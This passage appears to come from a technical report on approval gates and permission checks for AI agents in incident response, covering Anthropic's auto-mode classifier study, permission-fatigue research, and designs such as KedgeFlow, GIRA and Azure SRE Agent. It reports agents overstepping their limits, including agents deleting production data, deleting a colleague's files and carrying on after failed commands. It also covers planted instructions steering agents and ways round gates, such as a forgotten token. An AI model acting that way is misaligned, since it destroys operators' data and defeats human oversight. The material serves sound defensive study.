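That advice fits incident response well because the diagnosis often changes during an outage. At the invented shop, the agent could free disk space by moving the "tmp" table to cheaper storage, and an engineer could move it back if somebody asked for it at tax time. Redesigning the tool this way removes the need for approval, which is better than asking a tired engineer to guess what the table is for.

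Zhai and colleagues also tested a method that undoes an agent's work only as far back as the first action that conflicts with the new instruction. In an experiment with 1,008 runs of DeepSeek-V3 across seven methods, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for starting again from the beginning. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The tools were simulated and the researchers had labelled them in advance, so the experiment shows the value of correct labels but doesn't test whether anyone can produce them for a live system.

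Their definition of a reversible action is also looser than R1. They treat creating a file and deleting it as exact opposites. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, dropping a newly created table destroyed a row that someone else had added. Undoing an action with its exact opposite is safe only if nothing has happened in between, which nobody can assume when several people and agents are working on an incident.

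### Who should assign the class

A model could save a great deal of work by assigning the class itself, but it could misclassify actions. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, and Replit's agent declared a recoverable database lost. An attacker who can plant text for the agent to read would also have reason to persuade it that a deletion is harmless. *POLAR* lets a model draft entries, but the software ignores them until a curator accepts them. Drafting seems the right role for a model, provided the curator reviews each entry rather than approving them in batches.

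Toolmakers know best what their tools do, and those who use MCP can label a tool as read-only or destructive. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. The standard's blog describes these labels as only hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A dishonest maker can label a deletion tool as read-only, and even an honest label can't show how dangerous a tool becomes when combined with others. The labels also have no category for compensable actions. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes, the decision to act or ask for approval changed for 61 of 481 tools.

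Many tools have no useful label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no safety labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found that only 12.9% had a label that meaningfully indicated whether the tool was destructive. Most of the rest had no such label or were marked read-only, where the distinction doesn't apply.

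Makers also tend to assume somebody else will ask for approval. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimate that 90% of destructive tools don't ask for confirmation themselves. They also examined 41 open-source programs and toolkits for running agents, and 32 had no approval step by default. Some tool makers said they expected those programs to ask, while the toolkits generally left the decision to whoever built an application with them. As a result, 60.7% of the pairings of a destructive tool with an application let the action run without anyone's approval.

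If every application asked for approval unless a tool was labelled safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, according to Yao and colleagues. But for tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of combinations that interrupt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Defaulting unknown tools to R4 has the same drawback. It is the right default for a tool that might delete a database, but a company that never classifies its tools will overwhelm its engineers with approval requests.

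Of the maker, the operator (the company that runs the system) and the model, only the operator can find out whether a particular table has a backup and who can restore it. The operator should therefore make the final decision about an action's class. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has companies classify actions when they write their policies, and requires explicit authorisation for actions that can't be compensated. The maker can supply the worst-case class and describe how to reverse the action, and the operator can lower the class where local backups justify it. It also seems safe to let a model raise a class when it detects something unusual, as long as it can never lower one.

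Operators make mistakes about their own systems too. PocketOS didn't realise what its token could do, and GitLab believed it had several kinds of backup when most of them were useless. If GitLab had classified its database deletions in January 2017, it would probably have rated them as more reversible than they were. A classification that relies on a backup should therefore expire unless somebody has recently restored data from that backup.

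## Do people catch dangerous commands? Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers

A person asked to approve an irreversible action has to notice when it is wrong. Atlassian's reviewers missed an error that deleted 883 customer sites, but one incident can't show how often reviewers fail. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which 1,053 people each had one chance to stop a dangerous command, and most of them approved it.

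### One request out of place

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In its newer auto mode, a classifier takes the user's place. This is a language model that judges each proposed action and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two:

1. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.
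2. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed.
4. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

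Those figures also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but people who approve everything quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner, so part of the drop may be because the people tested late were less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

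Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in this test. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why Claude Code would stop asking most users for approval by default. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

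### What users approve and what they reject

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many of them click without reading, but the approval rate can't prove this, since most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would also approve. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse the agent when they have something to think about. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a destructive step in one.

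Many users had also bypassed the approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People may therefore bypass an approval gate that interrupts them too often, which leaves them without its protection.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm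 of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the test. Users chose their own mode, and some probably chose manual approval because their work was risky. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm across all sessions.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering report, explains the classifier in detail. The agent can read and search files without a classifier check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the folder.

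The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, mainly for security. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

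The decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same material again, this time with reasoning. It works out what the command would really do and checks that against more than twenty rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, releases to production and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. It then checks for exceptions and for the user's permission.

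An action isn't authorised just because it serves the user's goal. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. But adding the second stage also misses more dangerous actions. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried something beyond what the employee wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

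In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the shared history. The engineers tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording they tried did more harm than good.

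The classifier has also stopped actions similar to those taken during an outage. In one long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

### When nobody has said what is allowed

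In an independent test in April 2026, auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used 128 operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. They attribute the gap to the different workload and do not treat the figures as contradictory.

A later experiment by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, helps explain the gap. They ran the same 128 tasks in newer versions of Claude Code and two rival agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%).

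In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the classifier approved, although the researchers' answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

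Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the three miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the classifiers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The researchers had taken the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete, but an engineer writing one during an outage might well leave something out.

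A human approver would have had the same difficulty. Nobody can tell from a deletion command alone that the files belong to a colleague, or that people may delete only their own. A company can write those limits down before an incident so that both the classifier and the engineer can use them.

Even with the limits stated, Codex's classifier mistakenly approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. In 15 of those 16, the explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. But an agent doesn't have permission to delete a colleague's file just because someone can restore it. Reversibility can justify skipping approval only for actions already within the job.

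### Would an on-call engineer do better?

The 13.6% figure doesn't apply directly to incident response. The testers didn't own the systems, wouldn't have to repair them, and had good reason to think nothing in a study environment could do real damage. An on-call engineer answers for the result and usually knows the system. She may also see only one or two requests in a night, if the agent asks only about irreversible actions, so the 17% from early in the sessions is a closer comparison than the 5%. Even those early testers, though, were working in a coding session full of requests.

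Other differences made the testers' task easier than an engineer's. They faced a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, whereas the wrong action in an outage often looks sensible. GitLab's engineer ran the right command on the wrong server, and the invented shop's "tmp" table looks disposable. The testers also weren't answering a page at three in the morning. An engineer would probably catch far more than 13.6% of obviously destructive commands on her own database, but that is little reason to expect her to catch a plausible one.

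Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineering report says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such infrastructure. The test doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people working through a stream of requests, not carefully reviewing one important change. But Anthropic gives no data on how much careful reviewers catch, so its advice rests on judgment.

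According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. An engineer who wants to approve each production change therefore has to select manual approval or have already set it as the default.

A company could test its own reviewers with Anthropic's method. During a practice outage, it could replace one of the agent's proposals with a destructive one, shown only as text, and see who approves it. This would be a far better measure of the approval step than its approval rate. The test would also help a company decide when to follow Microsoft's advice to automate the kinds of case that people consistently approve, since reviewers may approve consistently only because they have stopped reading.

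Even a poor reviewer may be worth waiting for if the wait costs little, a calculation that the section on security containment sets out.

### Asking less often

Software practitioners describe their habits in much the same way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

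But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This supports asking for approval only for consequential actions, since people at least intend to pay attention to those. These are self-reports, though, and the testers who approved clearly dangerous commands might have given the same answers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how extra requests can make a system less safe. The chance that a reviewer judges a request correctly depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and C, the number that the reviewer can handle before getting tired:

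r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request. After that, the chance of a correct judgment falls by 0.02 with each request, reaching 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays. Dangerous actions run unseen if the software sends too few actions for review, or reach an exhausted reviewer if it sends too many.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a language model had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced that to 42%. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% for sending everything.

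The best shares don't apply to real systems, because Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. The fatigue curve is also an assumption, and Anthropic's test suggests that it is much too generous. Turan assumes that an exhausted reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught when fresh. If reviewers miss that many even when fresh, sending them fewer requests will help, but it can't be the main safeguard.

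An experiment on permission rules supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of its assigned jobs and seven overreached, or went beyond those jobs. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the person. The last group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

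| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Overreaching actions that ran without asking | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Share of all overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Nearly halving the number of requests did not make people more careful. In the group with model review, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the person and let eight ordinary ones run, yet people approved 46% of the overreaching ones. This result is especially discouraging because the model picked out the right requests, but stopping them still depended on the person.

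People may like an action they didn't ask for, so not every approval was a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 agreed to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. But 12 of the 34 agreed to let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any of the assigned work, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that in advance, so keeping the choice open must have seemed prudent. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the approval gate works.

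Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more only for the group that wrote its own rules. The results were similar without the late recruits. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group still differed significantly from the group that approved every action, but not from the group with model review. Requests under "ask" came only from people who had chosen that rule, so the 67% doesn't prove that writing rules makes people more permissive.

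Engineers know more about databases than Yan's participants do, but they too can postpone a decision by choosing "ask". If a company knows that its agent never needs to delete a backup, it should remove the permission instead of having the agent ask an engineer. Willison also favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Engineers would then receive fewer requests, and those would concern actions that might be justified.

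### Showing what a command will change

A person who does read a request may still learn very little from it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, actions ran under automatic approval, often because the user was tired of hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough (a few reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

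Of the harms with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so the share is probably lower among agent mistakes in general.

An approver who sees only a command can't always tell whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

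Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It reports which files changed, what the command read and what it tried to send. Another model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. With Claude Code's own classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The researchers also built a harmless version of each task, with the same request and command. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report of the command's effects, but only 1.0% with it. Seeing the effects let the approver be strict about dangerous commands while blocking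 very few safe ones.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration (a change to how the data is organised), but the migration command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's classifier allowed the command because it was what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data was disappearing and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

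These tests used a model as the approver, so they don't measure how much such a report would help a person. It would probably help a good deal, because a person is missing the same facts. At the invented shop, a request to delete the "tmp" table could show its size, which department created it, and when somebody last restored it from a backup. The engineer might still not recognise the table, but she would know to ask the finance department. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that requests state whether an action can be rolled back and how.

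A team can rehearse a migration on a copy of the database, but the copy may differ from the original by the time the real command runs. Wu and colleagues also warn that Caper does not cover effects outside the isolated copy. An approval request for an email therefore has to show the full text and all recipients in advance.

### Approving a plan

Reviewing several steps together gives an engineer fewer decisions and more context for each. It also suits Claude Code's users, who already push back on plans much more often than on single commands. A useful plan for the shop would be to roll back the release, leave all tables alone, and stop once orders are going through normally. It should include a stopping point because agents in Fu and colleagues' benchmark often made the right repair and then kept changing things.

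An agent may not follow its plan, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to the agent's later actions. So approval of the plan shouldn't authorize an irreversible step. If the agent later decides it must delete the "tmp" table after all, it should have to ask again and show what has changed.

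Users can also review an agent's changes all at once, before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. In 11 other tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

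This design depends on the user's final review. When Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on their own harder tasks and left the agent to undo its mistakes, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. Holding back changes is also harder in an outage than with files, because a repair doesn't help customers until it reaches the live system. It suits preparatory work, such as editing a settings file, better than the restart that follows.

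Plans also give people a clearer way to refuse. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Rejecting a plan can rule out losing the data by any method, while refusing one deletion command may leave the agent free to empty the table some other way. Software still has to enforce that limit, because the agent could ignore it just as it could ignore an instruction to ask first.

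Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help reviewers keep track of what the agent is doing, rotation of reviewers, training to recognise fatigue, and practice that preserves technical skill. Their position paper doesn't test these measures together, but rotation would be easy to try. An engineer who has spent a long night approving restarts could pass a request to delete data to a colleague who has just come on duty, if the system can safely wait.

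## From approval to execution: KedgeFlow, GIRA, Azure and LegalZoom

An engineer can read a request carefully, approve it for good reasons and still get the wrong result. The command that runs may differ from the one she approved, or it may run twice. The system may also change before the command reaches it, as Amazon's address records did between the check and the deletion. An approval gate therefore has to cover every step from the agent's proposal to the record of what happened.

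### Deleting a damaged replica

Suppose the invented shop keeps its orders on a primary database server and two replicas (standby copies, like GitLab's secondary). The data on replica 2 is damaged, so the agent wants to delete that replica and make a new copy from the primary. A well-built gate would take the request through six steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal to delete replica 2. It identifies the server by a permanent ID, because people reuse names, and states that it expects the server to be a replica.
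2. Software checks the proposal against the shop's policy. It confirms that another healthy copy exists and looks up who may approve the deletion.
3. The on-call engineer sees the server's ID, its current role, how much data it holds and when somebody last restored a backup.
4. She approves, and the software issues a permission for this one deletion, valid for ten minutes.
5. A separate program, the gateway, compares the command with the permission and marks the permission as used. It confirms that the server is still a replica, then sends the command.
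6. The software records who approved the deletion, which command ran and what the result was, or that nobody knows the result.

The fifth step's check of the server's role is easy to leave out. Suppose the engineer approves the deletion at 3:10 and the primary fails at 3:12. The shop's standby system might promote replica 2 to primary despite the damage, and a deletion at 3:14 would then destroy the live database, even though the command had not changed.

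Only the gateway should hold the credentials for deleting servers, because logs and tickets can contain text that an attacker wrote to steer the model.

### GIRA: the model proposes, other software authorises

*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a workshop paper, proposes a design called GIRA for the first half of this path. The model only suggests actions, and a safety gate with several layers can allow each one, block it, rewrite it as a dry run, or escalate it to a person.

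Rewriting the shop's deletion as a dry run could show the engineer, before they decide, that replica 2 holds 80 gigabytes and serves no customers. But the agent needs to be told that nothing has been deleted yet. Otherwise it could assume that replica 2 is gone and repeat the mistake of Google's command-line agent, which carried on after a failed command.

The paper also sets out an evaluation protocol that measures detection and mitigation times, the blast radius, how often planted instructions succeed, and how often the agent takes unauthorised actions. Measuring speed as well as safety helps identify a gate that is safe only because it blocks everything.

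The protocol's first test covered five incidents, four kinds of planted instruction and nine versions of the agent in 2,250 simulated runs. Without a gate, planted instructions succeeded 64% of the time. With the full gate, none led to a forbidden action and the blast-radius score fell from 0.736 to 0.145, but mitigation took 4.7 steps instead of 2.4. A gate that checked only the policy and the format of each command let 4% of the planted instructions through.

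A script stood in for the language model. This isolates the effect of the gate, but a real model might react to a refusal by trying another route. The delay is also hard to judge from simulated steps, because in a real outage one of those steps could require waking somebody up.

### KedgeFlow: one approval, one attempt

In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) focus on what happens after approval and describe three failures. An agent with permission to take a test server out of service can present that permission with a production server's name filled in. Two tasks can present the same permission at the same moment, and separate checks may accept both. An agent can also send a command again because the reply to the first one was lost.

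Their protocol prevents the first failure with a grant, a digitally signed permission that specifies the action, the target, the parameters, the caller and the expiry time. If the agent changes "replica 2" to "replica 3", the request no longer matches the grant and the gateway refuses it.

To prevent an approval from being used twice, each approval creates a single-use allowance in a shared store. The gateway changes the allowance from unused to used in one indivisible operation, so two requests can't both claim it. A replacement grant uses the same allowance as the original, so it doesn't permit another attempt. The gateway obtains a credential for the target only after claiming the allowance. It then checks again that the policy hasn't changed before sending the command.

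This argument assumes that nobody restores an older copy of the shared store, but people often restore backups during incident response. Rolling the store back by an hour would make permissions from that hour usable again.

A lost reply is harder to deal with because the gateway has no record of the outcome. Retrying a deletion can do harm, as can retrying a payment. If the command identifies the server only by name, a retry could delete the new copy an engineer has just built under the same name.

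He and Yu therefore record the outcome as unknown and count the allowance as used, because otherwise a missing reply would turn one approval into two attempts. A second attempt needs a fresh approval. Before anyone issues a new permission, He and Yu also want reliable evidence from the target about what the first attempt did, and protection against the first command arriving late. Finding that replica 2 is gone isn't enough to mark the attempt as successful, since somebody else may have deleted it.

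This is clearly right for the shop's deletion, because a damaged replica can wait an hour while somebody investigates. It would be too strict for many restarts, because asking for approval again after every lost reply would prolong the outage. If a company has approved a set number of restarts in advance, each restart could have its own allowance.

He and Yu tested the single-use rule by having 32 or 128 clients compete for the same allowance. Across 82 allowances and 6,560 attempts, exactly one client succeeded for each allowance. They also ran twelve scripted tests of the whole path. The gateway refused altered requests before using up the allowance. When 32 identical calls arrived together, one went through and the gateway refused the other 31. In the lost-reply test, the simulated target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway refused the second call.

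Everything ran on one computer with a simulated target and no language model, and nobody tested a crash partway through. The results support the protocol's logic but don't show that it would survive a real outage.

One test deliberately used a policy that was too permissive. The gateway authorised a harmful action, which then ran exactly as approved. Good decisions can also conflict. He and Yu give the example of two agents, each approved to remove a different machine from a three-machine service that needs two. Either removal is reasonable alone, but together they break the service. At the shop, one engineer might approve deleting replica 2 while a colleague approves deleting replica 3, each having seen that another replica was healthy. The protocol would carry out both deletions because it doesn't yet coordinate separate permissions.

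The gate can also block a repair, because the gateway can't send approved commands if the shared store or the credential service is down. Amazon's engineers had this kind of problem when many of their repair tools needed the automation that had just failed. The gate should therefore run separately from the systems it protects, and engineers need an emergency route that the agent can't use. The agent must have no route except through the gate, or it could bypass the gate with a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS.

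### Stale approvals and approvals for another incident

A genuine approval can also be too old or belong to a different problem. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) tested runtime verification, in which software checks an agent's actions against written rules while the agent runs. One rule allowed a destructive repair only if an approval had been completed within the last six recorded steps and a copy saved within the last three.

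A small language model, Llama 3.2, ran a simulated incident four times under this rule. The software allowed the repair with a recent approval and copy, and blocked it when the approval was missing or too old. In the fourth run, the software allowed the repair but blocked a later report that contained a secret. The model couldn't satisfy the rule by writing that somebody had approved, because only the application's own approval check counted. Each case was run only once, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would be needed.

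Ferrando chose the limits of six and three for illustration. They count events rather than minutes, so an approval looks more recent than it is if the software doesn't count some diagnostic steps. A limit in minutes, along with a check that the replica's role hasn't changed, would be easier for the shop to understand.

In a larger scripted test, the agent made 34 requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked the approval and its timing, while another checked what outgoing reports contained and where they were going. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones.

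A separate test checked whether an approval for one incident could allow a report about another. When the software kept a separate history for each incident, it blocked all six unsafe reports. When Ferrando removed the incident's ID, an approval for incident A allowed a report about incident B. When the monitor tracked the reporting tool but not the approvals, it blocked both of the legitimate reports. A gate that tracks only part of the path from approval to report will therefore either miss mismatches or block legitimate work.

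The design also lets the agent try again properly after a refusal. A monitor that treated any violation as permanent would keep blocking the repair even after an engineer had approved it, so an agent that asked too early could no longer help. The checks take almost no time (a first, trivial monitor added about 0.28 milliseconds to a tool call), so nearly all the delay in an approval comes from waiting for the person.

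### Two gates in use

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent repairs systems that run in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes how the agent proposes and carries out changes, and its *User Roles and Permissions* sets out who may approve them. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, uses an agent to correct customers' records, as it explains in *Earning the Right to Act*.

| | Azure SRE Agent, in Review mode | LegalZoom's support agent |
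|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | Only people with the agent's Administrator role | Members of an authorised group. A stricter version requires somebody other than the proposer |
| What the approver sees | The proposed action and the agent's evidence, with Approve and Deny buttons | The diagnosis and the proposed change in a Slack chat thread, with Approve and Reject buttons |
| Who can make the change | The agent, with its own permissions or an administrator's | Backend software. The model can only propose |
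| Check before the change | Looks for locks that forbid changes to the resource | Reads the record again and rejects the change if the record has altered |
| If nobody answers | The change waits, with no stated time limit | The change waits, with no stated time limit |

In Microsoft's example, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use. The agent recommends a restart and gives three reasons: memory has climbed since 1:30, there were no recent releases, and a restart solved a similar problem in January. The administrator clicks Approve, and the agent restarts the program and checks that memory has fallen. The agent supplies all the evidence, so an administrator who wants to check it independently has to look elsewhere.

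The shop's deletion would never reach an approver in this system. The agent refuses delete and remove commands and directs people to Azure's website instead. For rare deletions this seems better than an approval button, because a person has to find the server and delete it themselves. But a ban on delete commands doesn't cover every destructive change, such as an update that shortens how long a company keeps its backups, which can also lose data for good.

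Only administrators can approve actions. Microsoft suggests giving that role to managers and incident commanders, while first responders get a role that can only request actions. An engineer woken by an alert may therefore have to wake someone else for approval, which provides a second opinion but prolongs the outage.

Other settings can remove the approval step. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and a matching tool then runs immediately, even in Review mode. An engineer who can't approve an action may therefore be able to waive the approval, unless an administrator has banned the tool everywhere. In Autonomous mode, an "ask" rule doesn't ensure human approval, because the system approves such requests automatically.

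New agents start in Review mode, but incident response plans default to Autonomous, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Even in Review mode, the approval buttons cover only changes to Azure infrastructure. Unless the company adds a separate rule, the agent can send emails without approval, so the shop's message to its customers would be sent without review.

Companies can add their own checks as small programs called hooks. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, if a hook crashes, the action goes ahead by default. This default, known as failing open, is wrong for a check that protects irreplaceable data, but the company can change it to block the action. When the main agent hands work to a child agent, the child can't pause for a person's answer. If a hook asks for approval before the child runs a command, the system blocks the command.

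### Lending an administrator's permissions

If the Azure agent lacks permission to run a command, an administrator can lend it theirs. The agent first tries the command and gets an error, then explains the problem and shows a button labeled "Grant permissions" instead of the usual "Approve action". The different wording helps because lending access is a bigger decision than approving a restart.

How much an administrator's approval permits in Azure depends on the task. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the system encrypts the administrator's credential and stores it with the approval. During what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent can reuse the credential for every operation in that task, but not for other tasks. An administrator who means to permit one change may therefore be giving the agent their access for the rest of the investigation, whereas KedgeFlow's grant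 covers one exact action. In Review mode the agent should still ask before each further change to Azure's infrastructure, but in Autonomous mode the approval to use the credential may be the only decision a person makes.

LegalZoom's engineers removed the tool for changing records from the list the model can see and left only a tool for proposing changes. The company considers this the most important decision in the design. After approval, ordinary software reads the record again and compares it with the values in the proposal before applying the change, in case the record changed while the request waited. By He and Yu's standard, a short gap may remain between the second reading and the change unless the database does both at once.

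LegalZoom considers it adjustable whether the proposer and approver must be different people, since a small on-call team may not have a second person awake. It gives no figures for how many proposals people approve or reject. When Microsoft opened the Azure agent to all customers, it reported that its own teams had used more than 1,300 agents to mitigate over 35,000 incidents. The announcement's headline figures don't include how many of those mitigations a person approved.

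Companies can collect such figures. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists a log entry for each approval or rejection, and separate entries for the start and end of every tool call. An engineer could look for calls with a start entry but no end entry, since their outcome may be unknown.

### When nobody answers

Nothing runs while a request is unanswered, but it could still do damage if somebody tidying up old messages later clicks Approve. LegalZoom's second reading would catch a record that had changed in the meantime, but not a change in circumstances, such as a new plan to recover missing orders from the damaged replica.

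Requests should therefore expire. Microsoft's *Building an operations assistant on Azure that waits for approval* (2026) describes a sample application without an expiry time or a way to cancel pending actions, though its developer writes that both are needed. The application gets several other details right. It stores the proposed action on the server and runs that stored version, so nobody can alter it in the browser. Only the person who made the request can confirm it, which stops a stranger from using it but doesn't provide a second person's review.

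Another developer's sample, in *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), treats a cancelled request or an unavailable answer as a refusal. The refusal stays in force while the agent continues with the same prompt. Otherwise the model could trigger a second approval decision by requesting the same tool again.

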